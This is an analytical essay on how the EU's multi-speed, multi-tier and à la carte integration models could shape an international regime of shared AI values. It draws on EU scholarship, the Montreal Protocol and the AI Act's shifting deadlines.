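# Multi-speed, multi-tier and à la carte models for a shared regime of AI values

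## What multi-speed, multi-tier and à la carte integration mean

In differentiated integration, several states share rules and institutions, but the rules do not bind all of them equally. The European Union (EU) is the best-studied case. Among its members, Denmark and Sweden keep their own currencies, and Ireland stays outside the Schengen area, the zone of passport-free travel. Norway and Switzerland are in that zone but not in the EU. Politicians and scholars have proposed dozens of names for such arrangements, most of which reduce to three models. In a multi-speed arrangement, the differences are temporary, and every member has a duty to reach the same end point. In a multi-tier arrangement, the differences last, and each state is in the same tier, either the core or an outer circle, for most of the rules. In an à la carte arrangement, each state picks its rules one by one, so the participants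 vary from rule to rule.

Governments that want common rules about what artificial intelligence (AI) should value face the same problem that led Europe to develop these models. Some could accept a full set of rules at once. Others agree with the rules but have no regulator or laboratory able to apply them, and still others have the means but object to part of the content. If a single text must bind everyone from the first day, either some of these states will stay out or the text will include only what the most reluctant will sign.

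*Grand theories, differentiated integration* (Schimmelfennig and Winzen, 2019) describes how deadlock arises in the EU. Major steps need the consent of every member, so when members want incompatible things, or some lack the capacity to take part, a single veto can stop the others from going further. Letting members that are unwilling or unable to take a step stay out of it removes their reason to veto it. No standing rule requires states negotiating about AI to be unanimous, so one refusal does not stop the rest from signing. But it does leave a gap in coverage, which for some AI rules could do as much damage as a veto.

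### What a regime of AI values could contain

A regime is a set of shared rules and institutions that several states accept for one field, such as civil aviation or the trade in endangered species. A commitment is one rule of the regime. Each commitment either binds a given state or does not, so a state's position is the list of commitments that bind it. AI values are the standards that govern what AI systems do, refuse, disclose and treat as important.

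Such standards can appear in several kinds of text. A national law might require any company that runs a chatbot to tell users that they are talking to a machine. A treaty might oblige each signatory to pass and enforce such a law. The companies that build large models also publish rules on what requests a model should refuse, how it should handle contested questions and whose instructions prevail in a conflict. Only states join a regime in the sense meant here, so a developer's rules enter it indirectly, when a state promises that developers under its jurisdiction will write a given standard into their rules and train their models to follow it. But a state may accept a commitment in full while its citizens use a model from abroad, whose developer answers to a government that refused it. The effect of the commitment then depends on whether the state also controls which models may operate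 on its territory.

An invented example makes the three models easier to compare. Suppose that a regime of AI values has five commitments:

1. Humans can correct advanced AI systems and shut them down.
2. AI systems give no help with weapons that could cause mass casualties.
3. An AI system discloses that it is an AI.
4. AI systems are even-handed in politics.
5. AI systems follow agreed norms on religion, family and sexuality.

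State A is willing and able to accept all five. State B is willing but not yet able. Its government supports the whole list but lacks some of the staff and testing facilities it requires. State C is able but unwilling. It has good regulators and engineers but rejects part of the content.

In *Flexible integration and the Amsterdam Treaty*, Alexander Stubb classified the EU's fifteen members of the late 1990s by willingness and ability. Stubb was a Finnish official in the treaty negotiations of 1996–97 and later became Finland's president. Eleven members were willing and able to join the single currency. The United Kingdom and Denmark were able but unwilling, and Greece was willing but unable. Sweden was unwilling and, on a strict reading of the entry criteria, also unable. The invented example leaves out this last combination.

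B and C are harder to tell apart than their labels suggest. Wallace and Wallace (1995), in *Flying together in a larger and more diverse European Union*, distinguish objective differences between states, such as climate or level of development, from differences of taste. Their examples of taste include the contrast between Ireland's strict abortion controls and Britain's permissive law, and Swedish disapproval of easily available alcohol. They judge that a union can accommodate objective differences much more easily, and warn that governments know this. A government can present a national preference, or an attempt to protect a commercial advantage, as an objective handicap. If B reports that it cannot yet test models for political even-handedness in its own languages, somebody has to check whether that is true. Commitment 5 consists almost entirely of matters of taste in this sense.

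### Exemption and exclusion

A state may stay outside a commitment by choice, which is called an exemption or opt-out, or be kept out of a right or policy it wants to join, which is called an exclusion. Schimmelfennig and Winzen describe the difference as freedom from the obligations of membership versus denial of its benefits. Telle, Badulescu and Fernandes (2022), in *Attitudes of national decision-makers towards differentiated integration in the European Union*, make much the same distinction between voluntary and involuntary opt-outs.

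A state can be excluded from a commitment only if joining brings a benefit that others can withhold. A duty to make chatbots identify themselves brings no such benefit on its own, so no one would have a motive to keep B out. But if commitment 2 came with access to a shared library of secret tests of what models know about pathogens, A might insist that B stay out until B could protect the files. B would then be excluded in the full sense, because it would be willing to accept the duty but unable to get the benefit.

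Schimmelfennig and Winzen expect that unable states will not always be excluded and unwilling states will not always be exempt. Poorer states have reason to ask for exemptions from costly regulation, and richer states have reason to push for excluding low-capacity members from policies that require a lot of administration. B could therefore be either exempt or excluded, depending on who wants it to be absent.

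*Ever Looser Union?* (2020), a later book by the same two authors, sorts differentiation by its purpose. Instrumental differentiation adjusts the rules to unequal economic interests and capacities, and in the EU it has mainly affected poorer new members. Constitutional differentiation accommodates worries about national self-determination, and it has given wealthier, nationally minded members opt-outs from the integration of core state powers. A delay for B while it trains inspectors would be instrumental. An opt-out for C from commitment 5, because it believes no foreign body should decide how machines talk to its citizens about marriage, would be close to constitutional, although EU scholars had powers such as border control and money in mind.

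### Three tests

Three questions are enough to place a regime among the models.

- *End point.* Does a rule bind every member to reach the same set of commitments in the end?
- *Same outsiders.* Do the same states stay out each time, or do the outsiders differ from one commitment to the next?
- *Common core.* Are there commitments that every member must accept?

Two examples show how the three states might divide up the five commitments. In the first, A accepts {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, B accepts {1, 2, 3, 4} and C accepts {1, 2}. B lacks only the means to apply commitment 5, while C accepts the two safety rules and considers the other three its own business. In the second, A accepts all five, B accepts {1, 2, 4} and C accepts {1, 3, 5}. B has signed what it can already enforce. C has refused outside rules on weapons research and political speech but accepts the norms on religion and family, which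 happen to match its own law.

| Commitment | Outsiders when the lists are nested | Outsiders when the lists cross |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Correction and shutdown | none | none |
| 2. No help with mass-casualty weapons | none | C |
| 3. Disclosure | C | B |
| 4. Political even-handedness | C | C |
| 5. Religion, family, sexuality | B and C | B |

In the nested case, each list is contained in the next: {1, 2} ⊂ {1, 2, 3, 4} ⊂ {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. The states can therefore be ranked, and if any state is outside a commitment, C is too. These lists could describe a multi-tier regime, or a multi-speed regime partway through, with A finished, B one commitment behind and C three behind. The text of the agreement determines which it is. If the treaty obliges B to accept commitment 5 by 2030, and C to accept 3, 4 and 5 by 2035, the regime is multi-speed. Without those duties it is multi-tier, even though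 every state's current obligations are the same.

Some writers require less than a dated duty. Stubb defines multi-speed integration by an underlying assumption that the other states will follow later, which does not oblige them to. A University of Oslo glossary, DifferentiGate's *What is differentiated integration and what is differentiation?*, even allows that under multiple speeds some states may end up in a different place. Under definitions this loose, someone who is hopeful about C can count almost any nested pattern as multi-speed. Wallace and Wallace describe a stricter German idea, *abgestufte Integration*, or graduated integration, under which all members agree on the objectives, the law sets the terms of each delay, and the states in front undertake to help the rest catch up. The stricter version is more useful here because the duty is the only thing that separates the two readings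 of the nested case. But a dated duty is harder for C to sign than for B, because B wants to arrive, while C would be accepting in advance something that it rejects.

States can miss their planned entry dates even where the law is clear. Romania, Bulgaria and Croatia had passed the technical assessments for the Schengen area, but vetoes by other members were still keeping them out when Telle and colleagues described their exclusion as nearly permanent. Croatia entered in 2023 and the other two fully in 2025. The Loop's *Differentiated membership, strategic necessity, and the risk to ever-closer union* argues more generally that exclusions and exemptions sometimes harden into structural divides. The end-point test therefore needs to be applied again once the dates have passed.

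Two states cannot be ranked if each accepts even one commitment that the other lacks. B accepts commitments 2 and 4, which C refuses, and C accepts 3 and 5, which B does not accept, so their lists are not nested. If nothing obliges B and C to converge, the regime is à la carte. If the treaty obliged both to accept all five commitments by 2035, the regime would be multi-speed, with members taking the steps in different orders. The end-point test therefore has to come before any look at the outsiders.

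Real lists will rarely be perfectly nested or fully crossed. A regime with thirty commitments and one swap is still multi-tier for practical purposes, because the usual definition requires only that the same states stay out of most commitments. The literature offers no agreed threshold for how many swaps make a regime à la carte, so this is a matter of judgement.

Both patterns have a common core, which is commitments 1 and 2 when the lists are nested and commitment 1 alone when they cross. A core is compatible with all three models, since even Stubb's definition of à la carte integration keeps a minimum number of common objectives. The core test only shows whether the states still share one regime. If C gave up commitment 1 in the crossed pattern, B and C would have no commitment in common, and only A's presence in both groups would connect them. Holzinger and Schimmelfennig's *Differentiated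 Integration in the European Union* describes a pure version of à la carte in which each policy has its own club, only the club's members decide, and there is no longer a fixed full membership of the whole.

The word "core" is also ambiguous, because writers on Europe use it for policies, countries and institutions. Here, "common core" always means commitments. A multi-tier regime also has a core of states that accept nearly everything. In the example, that core consists of A.

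| Model | Binding common end point | Same states outside each time | Common core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-speed | Yes, with dates | Often, until the dates pass | Yes, and it grows until it covers everything |
| Multi-tier | No | Yes, for most commitments | Normally yes |
| À la carte | No | No | Small or absent |

### Where the terms came from

The vocabulary came from European politics, and much of it began as a proposal or an insult. In November 1974, former West German chancellor Willy Brandt said in Paris that the economically stronger members of the European Community should integrate first and the others follow, with no permanent separation between them. Wallace and Wallace trace the phrase "two-speed Europe" to Brandt. The German newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* called the proposal stillborn.

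A year later Leo Tindemans, the prime minister of Belgium, set out the classic version of the idea in a report on European union. Plans for a monetary union had stalled, and Tindemans argued that no credible programme could require all nine members to reach every stage at the same time. States that were able to progress had a duty to do so, and the others could wait if the Community's institutions accepted their reasons as valid. The states in front would have to help those waiting, who would still take part in judging the results. Because every state remained bound to the same final objective, the scheme is fairly clearly multi-speed by the end-point test, although it sets no calendar. The smaller members disliked it and, according to Stubb, feared that it would create different classes of membership.

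Tindemans added that the scheme was not Europe à la carte. That phrase was already used for something to avoid before the sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf became the first to recommend the idea. Leruth and Lord (2015), in *Differentiated integration in the European Union*, credit him with introducing it in a 1979 lecture. "Variable geometry" appeared in French planning documents at about the same time. By 1985 Helen Wallace and Adam Ridley had distinguished eleven varieties, including two speeds, two tiers and concentric circles. The Single European Act, the 1986 treaty that prepared the single market, then gave the temporary model a legal basis by requiring that any exception for economies at a different level of development be temporary and disturb the common market as little as possible.

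Interest revived in 1994, when the German politicians Wolfgang Schäuble and Karl Lamers proposed a "hard core" of member states, and the terms multiplied. Stubb counted about thirty models in 1996 and later at least thirty-seven English expressions, seventeen French and six German. He called the result "semantic indigestion", and *A beginner's guide to differentiated integration in the EU* (2013) was still offering a way to reduce the confusion.

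Few of these words are neutral. Wallace and Wallace observe that talk of speeds reflected poorer countries' fear that the rich would leave them behind, and rich countries' fear that they would have to pay for the poor. The word "tiers" suggests that each state has an overall rating and little chance of promotion, so it appeals mostly to states that expect to be on top. The negotiators of the Amsterdam Treaty of 1997 settled on "closer cooperation", a phrase vague enough that hardly anyone could object to it. Parties to an AI negotiation would probably have the same sensitivities. B may accept a later date but refuse to sign a document that puts it in a second tier, even if the duties are the same.

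### Time, space and matter

Most later writers start from Stubb's 1996 classification, which tried to bring order to these models by tying each to one variable. Multi-speed integration varies by time, or *when* a state takes part. Variable geometry varies by space, or *who* takes part, and allows a permanent separation between a core of states and less integrated groups. À la carte integration varies by matter, or *what* a state opts out of. According to Stubb, multi-speed arrangements preserve the common body of law and its objectives, variable geometry goes beyond them, and opt-outs usually undermine them.

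Stubb called these categories ideal types and admitted that real cases mix them. Monetary union fit all three. It was multi-speed for the states that had accepted the entry criteria as a common goal. It would become variable geometry if some of those states never met the criteria. It was à la carte for Britain, Denmark and Sweden, which had chosen to stay out.

Holzinger and Schimmelfennig raised a more basic objection in 2012. They accept the contrast between temporary and permanent differences but reject the contrast between space and matter, because every case of differentiation involves both a territory and a particular rule that it is outside of. In the running example, C's absence from commitment 4 is a fact about both C and commitment 4. On their account, Stubb's second and third models differ in whether membership is fixed or flexible, that is, whether the same states form the inner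 group each time.

The objection seems right, and Stubb's own text contains some evidence for it. He reports that another scholar, Metcalfe, paired the questions the other way round, with "what" for variable geometry and "who" for à la carte, and suggested that à la carte might be a special case of variable geometry. Stubb finds his own pairing more useful. If two careful readers can swap the labels and both make sense, the labels don't refer to different things.

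Holzinger and Schimmelfennig propose replacing the three variables with six dimensions, which they use to distinguish ten models from the literature. All six can be turned into questions about an AI regime.

| Dimension | The question for an AI regime |
|---|---|
| Temporary or permanent | Must B and C catch up? |
| Territorial or purely functional | Do states join, or bodies set up for one task regardless of borders? |
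| Nation states only, or several levels | May a province or an American state accept a commitment on its own? |
| Inside the treaties or also outside | Are the differences written into one founding treaty, or do willing states sign side agreements? |
| Decisions by all or by participants | Does C have a vote on commitment 5 while it stays outside? |
| Members only, or also non-members | Can a state that never joined the regime adopt commitment 2 by itself? |

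Some of these carry over to AI better than others. The distinction between "inside" and "outside" the treaties presupposes a founding treaty and a large body of common law. A regime of AI values would begin without either, and its first members would have to decide whether to have a single treaty. The functional option may be more realistic for AI than for Europe. It was the only one of the ten models for which Holzinger and Schimmelfennig found no European example. In its strongest version, overlapping bodies each have one task and the power to tax and make binding rules. It is easy to picture a weaker version, such as an association that certifies how chatbots disclose themselves and is open to developers from any country.

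The two authors argue that fixed or flexible membership is the real difference between Stubb's second and third models, but they leave it out of their six dimensions. Schimmelfennig and Winzen's later scheme includes it. As Telle and colleagues summarise it, the scheme has a multi-speed model, in which exceptions expire; a multi-tier model, with a lasting gap between a more integrated core of states and a less integrated periphery; and a "multi-menu" (à la carte) model of overlapping policies whose membership varies because states pick and choose. The end-point and same-outsiders tests restate this scheme as questions.

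Telle and colleagues combine the two permanent models, multi-tier and à la carte, into one, which they call "Multi-end Europe". Their main argument is that both models give up the idea that all members are moving towards the same goal, while the multi-speed model keeps it. They were also studying how national politicians in the member states regard differentiation, and they doubted that politicians would distinguish three models invented by scholars.

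Merging the two permanent models is sensible for a study of attitudes, but it loses too much information for the design of a regime. With nested lists, C is the outsider whenever anything is at stake, whereas with crossed lists B and C are each insiders somewhere and each has something the other lacks. *Mapping Differentiated Integration*, a chapter of *Ever Looser Union?*, reports that EU differentiation has been mainly multi-speed, that a small and stable periphery formed around Denmark and the United Kingdom, and that there is no sign of a multi-menu pattern. The merger would hide the finding that one permanent model occurs in the EU and the other does not. The absence of menus in the EU is weak evidence about AI, however, because EU members accept a large body of common law when they join, which leaves limited room for picking and choosing. States that start with no common law on AI would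 not face that limit.

### The hard case of variable geometry

The term "variable geometry" fits the three models worst. Stubb groups it with tiers, concentric circles and hard cores, as a lasting separation between groups of states. DifferentiGate does the same and lists it beside "core Europe". Holzinger and Schimmelfennig put it among models in which each sector has its own regime, which brings it close to à la carte. They also list it under "matter" when they summarise Stubb, whose own table has it under "space". Missiroli (1999) treats it as the grey area between multi-speed and à la carte, and notes that the German hard-core paper of 1994 used "multi-speed" and "variable geometry" as synonyms.

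Part of the confusion about "variable geometry" comes from a change in its meaning. The metaphor comes from swing-wing aircraft, which change the position of their wings for different kinds of flight. Wallace and Wallace recount that French planners of the late 1970s had industrial and technological consortia in mind. Countries with the relevant firms and skills would join a given project, others would join a different one, and nobody meant to exclude anyone. Later users stretched the phrase into a safe, general term for any uneven participation.

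Stubb's examples do not fit his definition well, for the same reason. The definition refers to a core of states and a permanent separation, but the Airbus aircraft consortium, the Ariane rocket and the Eureka research programme brought together different groups of countries for different purposes. He also cites the early Schengen agreement, in which France, Germany and the Benelux countries went ahead by themselves. Those five are much closer to a core that reappears elsewhere.

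The arrangements called "variable geometry" fall into different categories under the tests. None had a binding common end point for all EU members, so none was multi-speed. Whether each was multi-tier or à la carte depends on which members took part. Suppose that A and B run a joint laboratory to test models for weapons knowledge, and A and C run a joint scheme for labelling AI output. An observer could call this variable geometry, and by the same-outsiders test it is à la carte. If A and B run both, with C outside each time, the observer could still call it variable geometry, although the regime is now two-tier.

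## Multi-speed: late joiners and a common end point

A state like B would probably find multi-speed the most attractive of the three models. But it works only if the delays end, so a lot depends on how the negotiators write the terms for them.

### How to build a temporary difference

The simplest device is a fixed end date. When eight central and eastern European countries joined the EU in 2004, the older members could keep restricting the entry of workers from those countries for two years. They could add three more years by notifying the European Commission, the EU's executive, and a final two only if their labour markets faced a serious disturbance. Each extension therefore needed more justification than the one before. Germany and Austria used all seven years, and their restrictions ended on schedule in 2011 without anyone having to vote to end them.

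The alternative is a readiness test, which ends the delay once the latecomer meets stated conditions. The Schengen area and the euro both work this way. A test protects existing members from the damage an unprepared partner could do, for instance by guarding a shared border badly. Its weakness is that the latecomer has to apply and someone else has to judge the application, and either can stop the process.

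Under both devices, how easily a state can prolong a delay depends on what happens if nobody acts. If the delay expires by default, the state has to persuade the others to extend it, but if the delay continues until a unanimous vote ends it, the state can prolong it alone.

The last element is the help for latecomers that Tindemans asked for. If B lacks inspectors and testing facilities in 2026 and nobody pays for them, it will probably still lack them in 2030, whatever the treaty requires by then.

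### Four premises

The argument for multi-speed is that a regime can take in latecomers from the first day and lose nothing except time. It rests on four premises:

1. The states differ in capacity or timing.
2. The latecomers accept the end point.
3. The deadlines bind.
4. The early group does not use the interval to settle the rules alone.

B satisfies the first two, but C satisfies neither. If the treaty obliged C to accept commitment 5, on religion, family and sexuality, by 2035, the extra time would not resolve its disagreement. C might still sign, for the sake of other benefits or because it doubts that anyone will enforce the date, but that would only postpone the dispute until the deadline. The word "late" is also slightly provocative here, because it implies that C will eventually adopt the others' view of marriage.

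A defender of multi-speed can reply that many AI commitments do depend on capacity, so a government can sincerely support them and still be unable to carry them out. To test whether a model gives useful help with pathogens, a state needs access to the model, protected computers and biologists with security clearance. To run an incident-reporting scheme, it needs an office that can tell a serious failure from a trivial one and knows whom to warn.

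The reply is correct, but it applies less widely than it seems to. Most of the five commitments combine a standard with a system for checking compliance. B could ban help with mass-casualty weapons tomorrow and start certifying models in 2030. Disclosure needs hardly any such system. Political even-handedness needs test questions in every national language, but C would object to that commitment even if it had them. Multi-speed therefore suits the checking systems much better than it suits the standards, at least where states disagree about the standards.

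Even if B's delay is honest, a developer that wants to avoid testing can release its model from B until B is able to test models. The harm from delaying a rule on disclosure would mostly stay within B, but with a rule on weapons, one untested model that people can use across borders might undo much of what A achieves. B would therefore need an interim arrangement, such as an agreement that A's laboratory tests B's models.

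The second premise can also become false over time. The EU kept Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic out of the euro when they joined in 2004, as it did all new members. According to *Eastern enlargement and differentiated integration*, the three later became so reluctant to adopt it that it is unclear whether they are still excluded or prefer to stay out. In the terms of the example, they began as B and moved towards C. Opt-outs that states choose for themselves may also increase reluctance at home. *How differentiated integration shapes the constraining dissensus* (2024) finds that such opt-outs reduced support for further integration between 1994 and 2018.

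The euro also illustrates the fourth premise. During the debt crisis of the early 2010s, the euro states founded a rescue fund, the European Stability Mechanism, under a treaty of their own. States that had yet to adopt the euro would now have to accept more on joining than they had originally agreed to. Schimmelfennig and Winzen, in *Cascading opt-outs?*, argue that a crisis alone is unlikely to deepen the divisions in an already uneven policy, but that new treaties and laws made in response tend to reproduce and extend them.

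The interval could matter more for AI, since few of the rules exist yet. The first group would decide which tests count, in which languages, and which answers are dangerous. If B joined the work on political even-handedness only in 2030, it might find a test built around two large parties, when its own parliament has nine. The obvious remedy is to let latecomers help write the rules before they have to apply them. The early group may resist, because it would be giving a vote to states that do not yet bear the burden of complying.

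### The European record

Most of what is known about how long European differences last comes from two datasets, EUDIFF1 for the treaties and EUDIFF2 for legislation. Winzen and Schimmelfennig explain in *Vertragsentwicklung und Differenzierung in der europäischen Integration* that the treaty dataset records a differentiation when a treaty rule is in force but has no legal validity in at least one member state for at least a year. Two states staying out of the same rule count as two differentiations, but one state staying out of many articles in the same policy area from the same year counts as one. Otherwise Schengen, which involves up to 175 articles, would count for far more than the restrictions on workers, which involve only one.

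The count covers only legal validity, so a state that accepts a rule and then ignores it is recorded as showing no differentiation. In a similar dataset for AI, a government could sign every commitment, enforce none, and still appear fully integrated.

How long a difference lasts depends heavily on how it arose. Schimmelfennig and Tekin's *Die differenzierte Integration und die Zukunft der Europäischen Union* distinguishes differences that arose when new members joined from those that arose when existing members extended the EU's powers. By early 2023, almost 90 per cent of the differences that arose when new members joined had expired. Those that arose when the EU moved into core state powers, such as money, borders and justice, were more durable, and over 40 per cent of all those ever agreed were still active. In total, 61 differences remained, the lowest number since the eastern enlargement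 of 2004 and 2007.

The countries that joined the EU in 2004 are the clearest example of delays that ended. According to *Eastern enlargement and differentiated integration*, which leaves out Cyprus and Malta, each country started with six treaty differentiations, except Slovenia, which had five. Four excluded the new members from the euro, Schengen, the free movement of workers and the free movement of services. The other two were exemptions, one from the competition rules on state aid and one that let governments restrict sales of land and property to foreigners. By 2013 only the euro exclusions and some of the property exemptions remained.

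Opt-outs from treaty revisions are much rarer. Winzen and Schimmelfennig looked at the four revisions from Maastricht to Lisbon and treated every combination of treaty, policy area and member state as an opportunity for a new differentiation. States used 29 of 1,893 opportunities, or 1.5 per cent. Twenty-five of these concerned core state powers, and most belonged to Denmark, the United Kingdom and Ireland. The estimated probability of a new differentiation rose from about zero to ten per cent if the state already had one in the same policy area.

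*Explaining differentiation in European Union treaties*, by the same two authors, offers an explanation. A member with a strong national identity can threaten to veto a treaty revision and obtain an opt-out in exchange for its consent. A poor candidate has no veto and badly wants to join, so it accepts whatever transition the older members impose. The short and long delays thus come from different kinds of state, roughly B and C.

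These patterns explain the finding that the EU has been mainly multi-speed rather than à la carte. *Mapping Differentiated Integration* places the multi-speed part in the market and related policies, and traces the tiers to core state powers. Even the small periphery has changed. Before it left in 2020, the United Kingdom held a seventh of all active differentiations. Denmark is now alone in the periphery. In June 2022, a few months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it voted to end its defence opt-out after almost thirty years, the first time a referendum had ended a Danish opt-out.

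A falling count does not always mean that states have converged, because a differentiation can also disappear when the state leaves the union, as the British ones did. The trend also depends on the unit of measurement. Measured by the share of treaty articles that fail to bind at least one member, unevenness rose from 1–2 per cent before the late 1980s to about 43 per cent in 2013. This is compatible with a falling count, because a few long opt-outs cover a great many articles.

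Most of the figures also come from one small group of researchers. In *A quantitative analysis of legal integration and differentiation in the European Union*, Chiocchetti (2023) used revised versions of their datasets for 1958–2020 and concluded that the EU uses differentiation in a "reluctant and eclectic manner". The low counts above are consistent with "reluctant", but "eclectic" suggests that the pattern is less tidy than a label such as "mainly multi-speed" implies.

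Of these figures, the encouraging 90 per cent applies least well to AI. It describes countries that joined an existing union, wanted to belong, and had to accept its whole body of law. The founders of an AI regime would be more like established states revising a treaty, each of which can refuse new common rules. States that joined later, once membership was valuable, might behave more like the entrants of 2004.

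### Two readiness tests that stalled

Bulgaria and Romania joined the EU in 2007 with a legal promise of Schengen membership but no date for it. Evaluators had to verify that each country was ready, and the governments already in Schengen then had to agree unanimously. The evaluators were satisfied by 2011, but the Netherlands objected for years to corruption and weak courts, which the technical evaluation did not cover. In December 2022 Austria blocked both countries over irregular migration, at the same meeting that admitted Croatia. Checks ended at airports and seaports in March 2024 and at land borders in January 2025, eighteen years after the two countries joined the EU, while most of the 2004 entrants had waited less than four.

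The case is hard to classify because the answer changes over time. In 2015 the two countries had a duty to reach the common end point and had met its conditions, but they were still outside, with no entry date in prospect. Judged by results, the arrangement would have looked two-tier. By 2025 it had turned out to be multi-speed, though very slow. The same could easily happen in an AI regime. For example, B might have to pass a security inspection before it could use the shared library of secret tests on pathogens. If the insiders also had to agree unanimously to admit B, it could pass the inspection and still wait for years because one of them distrusted B's foreign policy.

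Sweden is a latecomer to the euro that controls its own entry. It joined the EU in 1995 without an opt-out from the single currency, so it is legally required to adopt the euro once it meets the entry criteria. One criterion requires a currency to spend two years in the EU's exchange rate mechanism, which limits its movements against the euro. Each government decides whether to apply to the mechanism, and Sweden has chosen not to, so it remains formally unready. In a 2003 referendum, about 56 per cent of Swedish voters rejected the euro. Schimmelfennig and Tekin judge that Sweden could easily meet the criteria and lacks only public support.

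Denmark has a formal exemption from the euro, yet it takes part in the exchange rate mechanism and keeps the krone's value close to the euro's. Sweden is legally obliged to adopt the euro but lets its currency float. Their legal status therefore predicts very little about how close each country is to the monetary union in practice.

The newer members have the same legal duty, but Winzen and Schimmelfennig observe that whether they work towards the euro is really a political choice. Nine of the thirteen states that joined from 2004 onwards had adopted it by January 2026, when Bulgaria became the latest. An undated duty seems to be enough when a state wants to meet it, but has almost no effect otherwise. If a treaty required C to adopt commitment 5 "when ready", C could stay unready indefinitely without breaking the treaty.

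### The Montreal Protocol's ten years

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the most successful multi-speed arrangement outside Europe. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled substances per person per year could delay their obligations by ten years. The deadline for industrialised countries to stop using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, was eventually set at 1996. Developing countries had to freeze their use in 1999, cut it by half by 2005 and by 85 per cent by 2007, and stop in 2010. These intermediate steps let other parties notice a country falling behind long before the final date.

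More time was not enough to bring in China and India, which stayed out until the parties agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to cover the extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Industrialised countries pay into the fund, and seven developing and seven industrialised countries sit on its executive committee. The treaty states that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on this money and on technology transfer. The deadline therefore put pressure on donors as well as latecomers, since a donor that failed to pay would give the latecomers an excuse for missing it.

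The Protocol also dealt with the fourth premise. The end point changed during the interval, from a partial cut in CFCs to a complete ban. But the latecomers were full parties from the start, and under rules agreed in 1990, tightening the controls requires majorities of both developing and industrialised countries. Restrictions on trade with non-parties gave states another reason to join.

Compliance after 2010 was good but imperfect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. They could detect the rise from air samples without anyone's permission, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

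All this was easier for ozone than it would be for AI because the end point was a quantity in tonnes, substitutes for the chemicals existed or were on the way, and a ten-year delay for countries that used little did limited damage. A commitment to test models for weapons knowledge has no such natural unit, and ten years is a very long time in AI. Monitoring from outside is partly possible, because anyone can question a model that is open to the public, but there is no equivalent of an air sample for a model that a government or company uses only internally. The Protocol's combination of fixed dates, intermediate steps, money and a vote could still work where B lacks things that money can buy, such as laboratories and reporting offices.

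### The AI Act's moving dates

The EU's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), is the best available evidence on whether deadlines bind in AI regulation. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules were to apply in steps until August 2027. Each date is the same for all 27 members, so the Act is not a case of differentiated integration, and the EUDIFF method would count no instances of it.

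In November 2025 the Commission proposed to change when duties would begin for high-risk systems, those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and policing. FoxxeLabs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027* describes the main change, which was to tie the start of these duties to the availability of technical standards instead of a fixed date. The Parliament and the member governments preferred to keep fixed dates but make them later. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin.

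| Rules | Original start | Start under the law as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency, including disclosure that a user is dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | None (added in 2026) | 2 December 2026 |
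| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Leaseurope, a European federation of leasing companies, lists the two new high-risk dates in a summary. The law firm COBALT confirms that the date for the transparency duties has not changed, and the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL gives the date when the grace period for the new ban ends.

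The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives lack of capacity as the main reason for the change. The technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities and the bodies that assess whether a system complies. This supports the earlier reply in defence of multi-speed, because if the EU's own members could not set up the necessary standards and institutions in two years, a poorer state would have good reason to ask for longer. The pattern of delays also fits this explanation, since the disclosure rules need little of this support and started on time, while the high-risk rules need a great deal and were delayed by 12 to 16 months.

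Lack of capacity was probably not the only reason for the delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, points to the language of burden reduction and competitiveness that surrounded the amendment. Raposo thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only gave Brussels more time. On that view, the disagreement is about the Act's content, and a later date does not resolve it. Wallace and Wallace's warning that governments present preferences as inability applies to legislatures too.

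When legislators reopened the law to move the dates, they also changed the end point. The amendment narrows the definition of a safety component, which affects how many systems count as high-risk, and softens companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. It also adds the ban on sexual images. A latecomer that had planned for the 2024 text would have to revise its plans, and would have reason to wonder whether the 2027 and 2028 dates will also move.

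Enforcement has nonetheless begun for the parts of the Act that already apply. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and that civil society groups are urging EU leaders to support full enforcement. The Act will take full effect in August 2028 if the dates do not change.

The dates in an international treaty might be harder to move than those in an EU regulation. The EU can amend a regulation without the consent of every member, whereas a treaty amendment normally binds only the states that ratify it. But a state that missed its date under an AI treaty might face no consequence unless the treaty created bodies like the Commission and the Court of Justice, which can find an EU member in breach and fine it.

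## Multi-tier: a permanent core and outer circles

In a multi-tier regime, a core of states accepts nearly every commitment and makes most of the decisions. The states in the outer circles have fewer duties and less say, and because they never promise to catch up, they have no entry dates to miss. In the running example, A would decide how to test for all five commitments, while B and C would accept only the two safety rules and have, at most, a right to comment on drafts.

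A treaty that creates tiers must also specify whether outer states can join the core. The core is open if they can enter by meeting published conditions, and closed if membership depends on something they cannot change, such as the size of their economy, a date in the past or a list that the insiders write. Many cores fall in between, because the conditions are public but the insiders judge each applicant. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, recently proposed groups of this kind for Europe. As Liboreiro reports in *As challenges mount, a two-speed Europe emerges as a way out*, Draghi would let other states join, but not "those who would undermine common purpose". By that standard, A could reject C over its views on political speech even if C passed every technical test.

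An open core is still not multi-speed, because nobody has to enter it. Because entry is optional, it is easier for C to sign, but A need not help B get in.

### The case for a core

Supporters of a core for AI can point out that few places are able to build advanced systems. Companies in the United States and China train nearly all of the most capable models. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the chips they use, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits on those chips. An agreement among a handful of governments could therefore cover most of the development that matters, and adding 150 more governments would slow the talks without adding much direct control.

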